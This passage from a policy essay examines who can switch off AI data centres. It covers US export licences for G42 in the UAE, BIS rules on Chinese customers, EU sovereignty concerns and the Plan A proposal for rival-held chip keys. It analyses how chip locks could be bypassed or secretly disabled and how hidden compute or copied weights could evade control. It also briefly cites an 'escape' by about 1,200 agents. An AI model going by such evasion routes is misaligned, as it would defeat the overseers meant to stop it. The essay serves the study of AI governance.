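The licence mostly controls the next shipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. On 10 July 2026 its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), let the Emirati government, G42 and G42's cloud business, Core42, receive advanced chips without applying for a licence each time.

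For the two companies, this lasts only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their status. Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2026), their approval ends automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so the supply stops if BIS does nothing. A permission-to-run scheme has the same default, but this rule applies to buying chips and leaves the installed ones working.

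If G42 became a US company, the US government would gain jurisdiction over it, meaning the legal right to give it orders. But the machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, and control, meaning the ability to stop them, would stay with whoever was in the building. A G42 manager who received an American order to shut down and an Emirati order to continue would probably obey the Emirati order, because Emirati police could enforce it on the spot.

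#### The rule on Chinese customers

On 19 November 2026, BIS extended its controls from chip shipments to how the chips are used. Under a new rule that applies worldwide, anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. G42's approval doesn't exempt the company from this rule, because the July rule left restrictions on particular uses and users in place.

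The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so about 750 H100s would reach the threshold. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 1 MW, or 0.5 per cent of the power planned for the first part of Stargate UAE. A large site could exceed the threshold by taking on one substantial Chinese customer.

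Spreading the work over several buildings doesn't avoid the rule, which adds together sites that operate as a single pool. The rule also covers go-betweens. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a data centre counts as serving a Chinese company if it rents computing to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for one. The exporter must also obtain details of the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, so a data centre that keeps its customer list secret could lose its supply. The main exception is for computing used only to recommend products or content to users.

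The rule can also affect chips already running. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a data centre that starts providing the restricted service may need fresh US authorisation for equipment it has had for years. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't will face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The United States now claims a continuing say over how foreign data centres use American chips, but it still enforces that claim mainly by withholding future exports.

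#### What happens to chips already installed

Chavez notes that existing rules let the US government revoke all or part of an export licence without notice. Revocation could cut off new chips, spare parts, software updates and help from American engineers. It could also make continued use illegal under US law, although BIS has been reluctant to go that far. In guidance on 31 May about chips supplied for companies with Chinese parents, BIS (2026) told "bona fide" data centre operators that they didn't have to stop using or servicing their equipment "until further notice". Holland & Knight note that the guidance doesn't define "bona fide".

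Without a lock in the hardware, the chips themselves would keep working. If one in 20 failed each year and the owner could not replace any, 77% would still work after five years. Alvarez & Marsal present this as an advantage for the buyer, arguing that computing inside a site's own secure boundary isn't exposed to the kind of sudden cut-off that Anthropic's customers experienced. They also report that a sponsor of the Chip Security Act would eventually like exported chips to need time-limited signed licences, as Petrie's would. Owners would then need permission to keep running the chips as well as to buy them, which goes well beyond the current bill.

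A threat to withhold chips is strongest while the buyer still wants a lot of them. The first 200 MW is only 4% of the campus's planned capacity, so the UAE has much to lose by upsetting the US government now. It will have less to lose once the campus is full, at least until the chips become outdated.

### The host's fear of a foreign off-switch

Host governments worry that the same powers could be used against them. In June 2026, European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that one aim of the Commission's plans for technological independence was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Europeans had in mind the recent case of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had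 decided to disconnect him. It later corrected this, after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect him or lose the whole service.

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud and AI services into four assurance levels. As Chavez describes them, the lowest requires the infrastructure to be in the EU, and the highest requires full control of the supply chain, free from interference by any outside country. Government agencies would have to use higher-level services for more sensitive work, which could mean replacing an American supplier with a European one. American companies could be shut out of the middle levels because the US government can give them orders, though the Commission would have some freedom to certify foreign providers.

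The levels would deal with jurisdiction better than with control. A French company in a French building can ignore an order from Washington that would bind Microsoft. But Chavez objects that the company may still rely on American chips, software and updates, so the US government could damage its service without giving it any order. Only the highest level would remove that dependence, and Europe can't yet make enough advanced AI chips to supply it. The Gulf sites give reason to be more optimistic about the lower levels than Chavez is. A cut in supplies would leave a European operator's installed chips running, perhaps for years, whereas an off switch would work the same day.

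Cloud companies already sell partial protection. Amazon has a European service that EU residents operate, and Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft has to stop serving them. These arrangements can't override a US sanctions order, but they would slow its effects and make the order harder to hide.

A government can also reassure foreign users by giving up its means of interfering with a service. The United States once deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability. A promise to leave out the equipment is easier to trust than a promise not to use it, because a later president can't quickly restore the capability.

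The UAE has so far accepted a promise from American officials, who call their commitment to keep supplying chips "ironclad" provided that the UAE keeps to the security terms. In public, it shows little sign of doubt, and its ambassador in Washington said in May that the country was "not hedging" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). But in November the government's head of cybersecurity, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, called for data centres to be protected as "sovereign assets", and said the protection must extend to every supplier with remote access (Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026)). At Stargate UAE, those suppliers would presumably include the American companies through which Washington could stop the chips.

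### Leverage without a procedure

The Gulf sites are better described as overlapping leverage than as split control. Britain and the United States agreed in advance that launching a Thor missile would take both their keys. In the Gulf, each government can hurt the other's interests in the data centre, but their published terms are mainly about keeping American technology from reaching China. Those terms include no rules on who may order a dangerous AI system to stop, whom that person must consult, or who decides when it can restart.

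This matters little for a quick stop, because either government could probably halt most of the campus on its own. Their separate power to do so also makes a false stop more likely. The weakness is in the part that local staff run, where the host can stop the chips within hours but the United States can't stop them at all if the host objects.

If the governments quarrelled, each would have several options short of a shutdown. Just Security pointed out that the United States could limit or withdraw export licences if it believed the Gulf states had broken the terms. If the Gulf states thought Washington wasn't meeting its obligations, they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. The UAE has also promised to invest in data centres in the United States, and could withhold that money too. These options give both sides reasons to avoid a quarrel, but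 a dispute over oil or Iran could lead one of them to turn off an AI service even though nothing was wrong with it.

A seizure by the UAE would test the arrangement most severely. OpenAI could erase or lock its models from abroad if it acted before losing its connection, but the UAE would still have working chips and could run other models on them. The United States could then respond only with economic pressure, which would work slowly, unless it was prepared to use force against a country it designated a Major Defense Partner in 2024.

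The two governments could improve on this without new hardware. They could agree that either may pause a named job for 24 hours, that both must consent before it restarts, and that hospitals and other essential services stay on during the pause. The security consultant already collects records that both could use as evidence. A pause with a fixed end would also alarm the host less than a power to revoke everything without notice.

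#### When somebody else stops the site

Iran, rather than either of the two governments, caused the most drastic interruptions so far. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map. Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

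According to Reuters, Emirati officials are now likely to spread the rest of the 5 GW over several places. They are also considering underground halls, air defences, and backup power and cooling. G42 says work is progressing as planned. The changes would protect the chips from missiles but make a deliberate shutdown harder, because officials would have to cut the power at several sites, each with its own grid connection and generators.

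An attack could also cut the links between the two governments. Under the present arrangement the surviving chips would keep running, as the UAE would want for its ministries and banks. If the chips needed regular signed permission from Washington, Iran could stop them all by cutting enough cables for long enough, without hitting any data centres. A host in a war zone would therefore have good reason to insist on long licences or on a signing office of its own.

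## Shared control between the United States and China

The United States and China have no arrangement for sharing control of AI data centres. They would have to share control while each suspected the other of secretly training a dangerous AI, whereas the United States and the UAE both want their shared data centres to succeed. The most detailed proposal for a US-China arrangement is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. Under Plan A, each country would hold a key to the other's newest AI chips. The chips would also be located where the other country's army could reach them if the keys failed.

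### A slowdown that neither side takes on trust

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, is best known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown".

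The slowdown is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and so improve themselves faster and faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes three steps that would let each country check on the other:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so both countries could station auditors there.
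2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest.
3. They move nearly all the chips, old and new, into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

Alexander says the monitoring equipment for those sites would take a year or two to get ready.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models and what their research data centres are doing, though customers' conversations would stay private. In 80,000 Hours' July podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo explains why he prefers this to visiting inspectors. A company inspected once a month could misbehave between visits, and experts could disguise a dangerous experiment as harmless safety research. If the logs appeared online as the work happened, rival companies would read them too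 and would have good reason to point out any danger.

Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. The extra compute would help the economy and let developers use safer designs that need more of it, but it would also make any later race much faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, calculates the effect of growth in the world's AI compute, which would be roughly 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion would therefore be 25 times faster (5 × 5) by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. One that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

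### A key with an army behind it

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing it, returning both to roughly where they were when they signed. Kokotajlo suggests two ways to make that possible and recommends using both.

The first is a key held by the rival government. An American chip would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and a Chinese chip would need them from the United States. The messages give permission to run, much as in Petrie's design, except that the rival government signs them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that either country could halt the chips in any of the data centres. For a single chip the two descriptions are equivalent, because the owner can always switch off its own machine, so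 the chip runs only while both countries allow it. Alexander adds in a footnote that the technology might not be ready in time, and that cruder kill switches would have to be used until it was.

Daily licences looked like a reasonable compromise for preventing a forbidden training run on today's hardware. But by Davidson's arithmetic, a country in 2040 could finish an intelligence explosion before its last daily code expired. Hourly codes would expire soon enough, but a broken cable would then stop much of a country's AI within an hour.

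Under the second method, each country would build its new data centres where the other could seize them by force. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada. American troops could hardly defend a site in Mongolia, which borders only China and Russia, and Chinese troops would be no better placed in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would send soldiers to take the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their own chips first to prevent their capture. He thinks such seizures would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres outside Washington.

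Plan A proposes giving each side a key, but relies on the threat of force until somebody builds the system. The two methods also conflict. If an American chip in Mongolia needs only a Chinese code, Chinese soldiers who captured it intact would have both the chip and the code. The chip should therefore also require a code from its owner. This would make it a true two-key machine, and the captors would have to break the lock before they could use it.

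The host country becomes a third party that can stop the site from operating. Kokotajlo says that Mongolia might demand to see the work inside, or even to own part of the site, and that these terms might make the bargain attractive to a country with no AI industry. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he would ask another country. He also expects long quarrels over which countries should be able to destroy what. In Davidson's example, Europe catches up and presumably places some data centres within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could then stop only some of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to stop the rest. China and Europe could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

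### Sabotage, a treaty or a common owner

A state can threaten a rival's data centres without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage the attempt. Nobody holds a key in this scheme, so each state relies on attacks such as hacking or missile strikes, which the other has every reason to defend against. Plan A could be described as an attempt to keep the deterrent while making it less violent and harder to defend against.

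The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on law and inspection. It would set up an executive council with the United States and China as its first members. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would find AI chips and bring them under monitoring. Inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

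The draft treaty measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires official approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would prohibit another run of that size. The limit of 16 H100 chips for an unmonitored cluster fits these thresholds fairly well. At 300 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about 24 days to reach the lower threshold and more than six years to reach the upper one.

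Approval for the middle range is a legal form of permission to run. If the council had two members and both had to agree, each could veto any such run. But the treaty would require this approval without the chips enforcing it, so a country could ignore a refusal and carry on. Other members would respond with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt the work themselves. The treaty therefore ultimately relies on the same kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, although it would first make a violation easier to detect.

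A third possibility is to give most frontier compute to an international body, which would keep it in a few secure places. The body could stop a project by cutting off its access to the chips and models. The member states would also keep off-switches, some operated collectively, that they could use against the body or each other.

The voting rule for those switches would matter a great deal. Suppose ten states each judge independently and, as in the earlier example, wrongly call for a stop in 1% of safe cases. If any one of them could stop the work, false stops would occur in almost 10% of safe cases. If any three had to agree, the figure would fall to about 0.01%. Real states would not judge independently, since allies share intelligence and interests. Three members of one alliance could shut down everybody else unless the rule also required a vote from the other side. Simmons devised this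 separate quota for treaties, and it would again let each camp veto a stop.

### Three rules for two rivals

With only two governments, designers have to choose among three rules. The first, which might be called separate switches, lets each country stop the other's sites while its own keep running. The second, a linked switch, lets either country stop the sites in both countries, but only by stopping all of them at once. The third, joint permission, requires every site to have current permission from both governments, and either can refuse it for a single site.

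| | Separate switches | Linked switch | Joint permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest alarm | Fast, but it looks like an attack on a competitor | Convincing, because the accuser loses too, but slow to be used | The accuser can refuse one site and leave the rest alone |
| Bluff for concessions | Believable if the victim is afraid to retaliate | Hard to believe, unless one country needs AI much less | Easy, because a late signature is enough |
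| Breakdown of the deal | Each side wants to act first | One decision stops both sides | Everything stops when the last permissions expire |

*AI 2040* contains a good example of an honest alarm. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. This would be very valuable but would also undermine safety tests, because a model could pick up dangerous abilities after passing them. Chinese regulators consider the technique acceptable, but American regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

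If the Americans had separate switches, they could turn off China's data centres while keeping their own running. China could reasonably suspect that the real purpose was to gain a lead. A linked switch, which would shut down both countries' data centres, would remove that suspicion, since no government would shut down its own industry just to disrupt a rival's. But it would be far too broad a response to one company's experiment. With joint permission, the Americans could withhold consent only from the site running the experiment. China could withhold consent from an American site in return, but the presidents' dispute would then be limited to two data centres.

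#### How sure a government would have to be

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government rates the harm from a rival's superintelligence at 100 and the loss of all its own AI data centres at 20, and that acting would certainly prevent the harm. Using a linked switch guarantees the loss of 20, so the government should act only if it thinks the chance of the harm is above 20%. With separate switches and an even chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 10 and the threshold drops to 10%. If the government refuses permission for one site out of 20 and expects to lose one in return, the expected loss is 1 and the threshold drops to 1%.

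Those thresholds would rise as the economy came to depend on AI. If the harm from losing the data centres were 60 instead of 20, the thresholds would be 60%, 30% and 3%. A government with a linked switch could then have reason not to use it even when it thought the danger more likely than not.

#### Threats over something else

Joint permission is the easiest of the three to abuse because a government loses little by withholding it. A government that wanted a tariff removed could let its signatures arrive an hour late for a week and blame the software, without making any threat. Kokotajlo doesn't want countries deleting each other's compute over a trade dispute, so he proposes making the destruction so expensive that nobody would use it for anything less than a grave danger. He would leave smaller disagreements to tariffs and the usual diplomatic pressure, such as not inviting the other country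 to the Olympics.

The threat of mutual destruction deters less well if one country would lose more than the other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay with replies from one of the plan's authors, considers a China that depends less on AI chips than the United States does. China might then trigger the destruction on purpose to gain a relative advantage. Davidson's figures suggest the opposite risk. Each country would keep some compute in "cold storage" that the other couldn't touch, in proportion to what it had before the deal. In 2040 China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both lost everything outside storage. In a contest over AI alone, the United States would therefore have more to gain from mutual destruction.

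#### When the deal breaks down

Separate switches would be most dangerous if a war over Taiwan ended the deal, because each side would fear that the other was about to switch it off and would want to move first, or to disable its own locks before the order arrived. With a linked switch, neither side gains an advantage by acting first. Under joint permission, the chips shut down without anyone deciding to, because they run out of codes once the two governments stop talking. An earthquake or a cyberattack that cut the governments off from each other would have the same effect, so hospitals and banks should have longer permissions, provided that their sites are too small for a dangerous training run.

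The two-of-three rule, which did well in the earlier examples, is hard to use here because a third country would have the deciding vote, and both powers would have to trust it with their economies. The critical essay similarly argues that any voting rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. The two powers might let a neutral country decide something smaller, such as whether a site should stay off for another day while inspectors looked at it.

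### How much time a key buys

Under all three rules, whoever holds the chips can try to bypass the locks. Suppose China stopped sending codes to a site in the United States with 100,000 chips, and American engineers had already learned to bypass the lock and could rework 1,000 chips a day. They could restore a tenth of the site in ten days and all of it in 100 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion on a tenth of the compute would run about five times slower.

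China's key would give it a useful delay of days or weeks, but not a permanent veto. During that time, China would know that the deal was over and the United States would not yet have recovered, so China could negotiate, impose sanctions, start building or, at worst, attack the site. The delay depends on American engineers starting work on a bypass only after the codes stop. Davidson warns that a country could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand, in which case the key would provide no delay.

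Inspectors can make that harder with random checks, like those Petrie proposes for finding altered chips. An owner with altered chips would therefore want to refuse inspections, so a refusal is itself a warning, perhaps the most useful one the scheme provides.

Moving the chips to a third country removes the owner's biggest advantage, that its own police and army surround the building. Davidson thinks the owner might still fly in troops to hold the site for a few days. By 2033 two weeks would be enough. He proposes banning any American military presence near American data centres or the country that hosts them, with the same rule for everyone else. The owner could also copy its model's weights and its new methods to a safe place just before losing the building. The rival would then destroy the chips but leave the owner with the most valuable results.

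### Whether anyone would press the button

Davidson is more worried that the threatened government would be able to act but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking for fear of being attacked in return. Here the same fear would discourage a government from enforcing the deal. If the United States broke it, China might leave American data centres alone, knowing that if it destroyed them it would lose its own.

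The threat would have to cover much more than data centres. A country that kept its chip factories could soon replace what it had lost, and a country with billions of robots could soon rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore also keeps chip factories and robots in special zones within the rival's reach. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy in both countries. Davidson points out that Nvidia, a single company, has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger lobbying against this arrangement.

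Kokotajlo agrees the costs are huge and says they should be. He also accepts that a bluff might fail. In his example, a new American president, encouraged by real progress in safety research, lets companies start an intelligence explosion. Other governments are nervous but not frightened enough to wreck the world economy, so they can only hope the Americans are right. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to study the problem and the other governments would have judged the risk to be fairly low.

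That second reason is weaker than it sounds. In the numerical example, a government with a linked switch and a loss of 60 would do nothing about a 50% chance of catastrophe. Its inaction would show only that the remedy carried a large loss. Kokotajlo himself says his greatest worry is regulators mistakenly approving something dangerous.

One of Davidson's two proposed solutions is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but nobody could correct an error. Even if such a system raised a false alarm only once a century on average, the chance of a needless bombardment within ten years would be nearly 10%. It would also give AI control over an extremely destructive attack, even though the safeguard is meant to protect against AI.

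Davidson's other idea is to stop building chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, there would be no large stock of new compute to race with. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but he still leans towards Plan A because chips can be destroyed and algorithms can't be uninvented, and because new designs are more likely than bigger versions of old ones to break existing safety methods. Davidson replies, in effect, that the starting point matters more than the final answer, because a hardware freeze is easy to relax later, while it would be very hard to persuade people to tear down what they had built in a boom. Davidson's argument seems better for this scheme, since its switch might not work.

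### Objections and replies

The critical essay criticises Plan A for describing in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's compute while saying almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute before that. It asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The plan's author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that openness with a deterrent was better than the present situation, and that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The lack of a dispute procedure is a serious gap. The Gulf agreements have the same gap, but under them neither government has to put its whole economy within the other's reach.

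A comment on the essay adds that nothing shows that an AI project has become dangerous as conclusively as radar can show that missiles are in the air. The governments would have to rely on experts who disagree, and each would know that the other might use the experts' disagreement as an excuse.

China would not trust a monitoring chip from Nvidia, nor would the United States trust one from Huawei. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that the data centre record its own activity and give the inspectors only a hash, or short fingerprint, of each record. Later the inspectors pick some records at random, and the data centre must feed the originals into a sealed computer. This computer checks them against the hashes and gives only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand. The inspectors rely on it to report correctly, and the owner relies on it to reveal nothing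 else. Only some simple analogue parts, which both sides can examine, need everyone's trust.

This would suit a long-term treaty better than an emergency, because the inspectors only learn what happened afterwards, and Davidson's two weeks leave little time for a dispute about the result.

No safeguard can find everything, so a government might hide chips and train an AI in secret. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the plan's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. Kokotajlo replies that people who fear such a small project should fear the present race even more. He argues that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's largest companies could do it in months. If AI progress needs enormous compute, the hidden cluster is too slow to matter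 for several years.

The reply is a good defence of having some agreement, but a weaker defence of Plan A, which makes companies publish their methods and so would give a secret project access to the world's best research. Davidson notes that such a project could also use techniques that the agreement had banned for everyone else. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one critic argued that open research might produce an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, after which no data centre lock would help. Defenders answered that Plan A also slows research on algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would go further by prohibiting research that leads towards superintelligence, using interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban.

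Alexander addresses the concern that Plan A would create a surveillance state by comparing its rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The rules would apply to AI chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. He concedes that the plan would stop companies from training new models for anyone to download and might eventually require limits on consumer chips. On the whole, he thinks it would burden the chip industry but not other people.

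His comparison answers the complaint about registering chips, but not the critical essay's complaint about the taps that would let governments read what passes through the data centres. If people come to use AI for everything, governments could see all of it. Plan A would guarantee that companies kept no record of customers' conversations only on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a millionth of the 100 billion it would allow without that guarantee. The plan's author answered that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled AI, and that Plan A would still work with far more private computing. Since the plan can work with less access, it would be better to remove the excess, because a later government could keep the taps and drop the safeguards.

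Plan A assumes that China will want a deal because it is losing the race. The critical essay puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that a confident China, ahead in batteries, robots and much else, would accept such an intrusive agreement to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal. Davidson sees a problem for the United States in any case, because under Plan A China would nearly catch up in compute and learn every published method, leaving it in a much stronger position if the deal failed.

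Past agreements have a mixed record. Alexander notes that the American and Russian treaties limiting long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He cites the scenario authors' own estimates of a 3% to 15% chance that something like Plan A happens and an about 48% chance that it then collapses or is badly weakened within ten years. On those figures, the chance that the two countries sign a deal and keep it largely intact for a decade is about 2% to 8%.

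President Trump, who has dismissed an AI takeover as a hoax, seems unlikely to improve those odds. Kokotajlo now wishes that his team had begun the story with the United States regulating its own companies and turning to China only if China raced ahead. He suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, down from perhaps half today. The United States could do this without giving China a key. He guesses that it would slow American progress by a quarter to a half, and argues that it would also slow China because Chinese companies get so many of their ideas from American ones.

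## How much AI compute these schemes could reach

A key can stop an AI chip only if the chip has a lock and its location is known. All the arrangements described so far are therefore limited by their coverage, the share of relevant AI compute they can stop. A high coverage figure can also be misleading, because even a small uncovered fraction of the world's chips is now a very large number.

### The world's stock of AI chips

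The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the stock of AI compute by adding up chip sales. Since some chips are much faster than others, its *AI Chip Sales* converts them all into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano 2026), a business newsletter, gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025. Timing may explain much of the gap, since Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies that the main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025.

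Nobody seems to have published a total for late 2026, but the growth rate allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, suppliers would add about 33 million H100-equivalents over the year and bring the total to about 54 million. This estimate could easily be wrong by a third. Epoch AI's sales figures are themselves uncertain, leave out smaller chip designers and don't subtract chips that owners have retired.

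Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so an outsider could stop either company through the companies it rents from. But a scheme that covered only the leading developers would miss most of the world's chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, or 8% of Cuofano's total.

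Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the two governments could stop all the chips on their own soil but no others, they would miss about 18%, or nearly 10 million H100-equivalents on the 2026 estimate. The United States could reach some of those chips through American companies abroad, as it could in the Gulf.

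Power interlocks at the ten largest sites in Epoch AI's data would cover about a seventh of the estimated stock. Those sites add up to about 7.4 million H100-equivalents, counting the capacity Epoch AI expected to be running by the end of 2026.

### What the missing 1.5% could do

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, reports that Plan A proposes tracking 98.5% of chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the plan's estimate that China could secretly divert up to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Tracking chips is easier than stopping them, so 98.5% is best read as an upper limit on the share these schemes could cover.

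Suppose the other 1.5% belongs to one secret project planning a training run of 10²⁷ operations. That is twice the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI lists as publicly known. Based on the stock at the end of 2025, the project would have about 320,000 H100-equivalents. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed, together they would perform 1.28 × 10²⁰ operations a second and finish the run in 7.8 million seconds, or 90 days.

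| Date | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Missing 1.5% | Time for 10²⁷ operations | Coverage that would leave only 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 21.3 million | 320,000 | 90 days | 98.5% |
| End of 2026, projected | 54 million | 810,000 | 36 days | 99.4% |
| End of 2027, projected | 137 million | 2.1 million | 14 days | 99.8% |

A fixed percentage therefore gives less protection every year. By the end of 2026, the missing 1.5% would have about three quarters of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

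The leading developers' training runs are growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs now take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the secret project would need six months to match one. If a shutdown halted everyone else's training, though, the project could overtake them by continuing its own.

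The example overstates the secret project's likely compute by assuming that it has every missing chip. Some of those chips would belong to small companies that had lost their paperwork, and others to governments that distrust each other. If 20 owners split the 810,000 chips equally, each would need almost two years for the run. An estimate of coverage should therefore include the number of chips any one owner could have hidden, as well as the total number missing.

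### Why scattered chips train more slowly

Training a large model is split across many chips, each working on part of the data or part of the model. The chips must repeatedly combine their results before any of them can continue. Very fast cables carry this traffic inside a data centre. Epoch AI notes that bigger single sites make it easier to train more capable models.

A secret project would have trouble hiding 810,000 H100s at one site, because the chips, servers and cooling would need about 1.1 GW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It could split the chips among 100 sites of 11 MW each, which would look much like ordinary industrial buildings, but the sites would then have to exchange results over long-distance lines.

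If the model has a trillion weights and each site must send two bytes per weight after every training step, each site sends 2,000 GB per step, which takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. If the computation for a step takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Newer methods let each site work alone for longer. If the sites exchanged results only once every 500 steps, they would spend about a quarter of their time waiting, and the 36-day run would take 47 days. In practice it would probably take longer, because the model tends to learn less from each step when sites combine their work less often, and all the sites have to wait for the slowest one at each exchange. Scattering the work across sites still slows training, but these methods have made it a much weaker safeguard.

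### Running a finished model takes far fewer chips

Running a trained model doesn't require a large cluster. If a model's weights fill 1,000 GB, 13 H100s with 80 GB of memory each can hold them, and two ordinary eight-chip servers can run the model with some memory to spare. Those 16 chips would fall just within the limit for unmonitored clusters in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

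The missing 810,000 chips could run about 50,000 such copies, each serving many users or agents at once. The whole stock could run more than three million copies, so 98.5% coverage would still make a great difference. But the missing chips would be far more than enough for an attack like OpenAI's July escape, which involved about 1,200 agents.

Running copies are also much easier to move. The 1,000 GB of weights would take 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, or could fit on a portable drive. Inspectors might have weeks to stop a forbidden training run after discovering it, but less than 15 minutes to stop the first copy of a finished model from escaping.

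#### Weights that are already public

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, no key holder can recall them, and shutting down the developer's data centre does not affect other people's copies. The same is true of stolen weights, though fewer people may have them.

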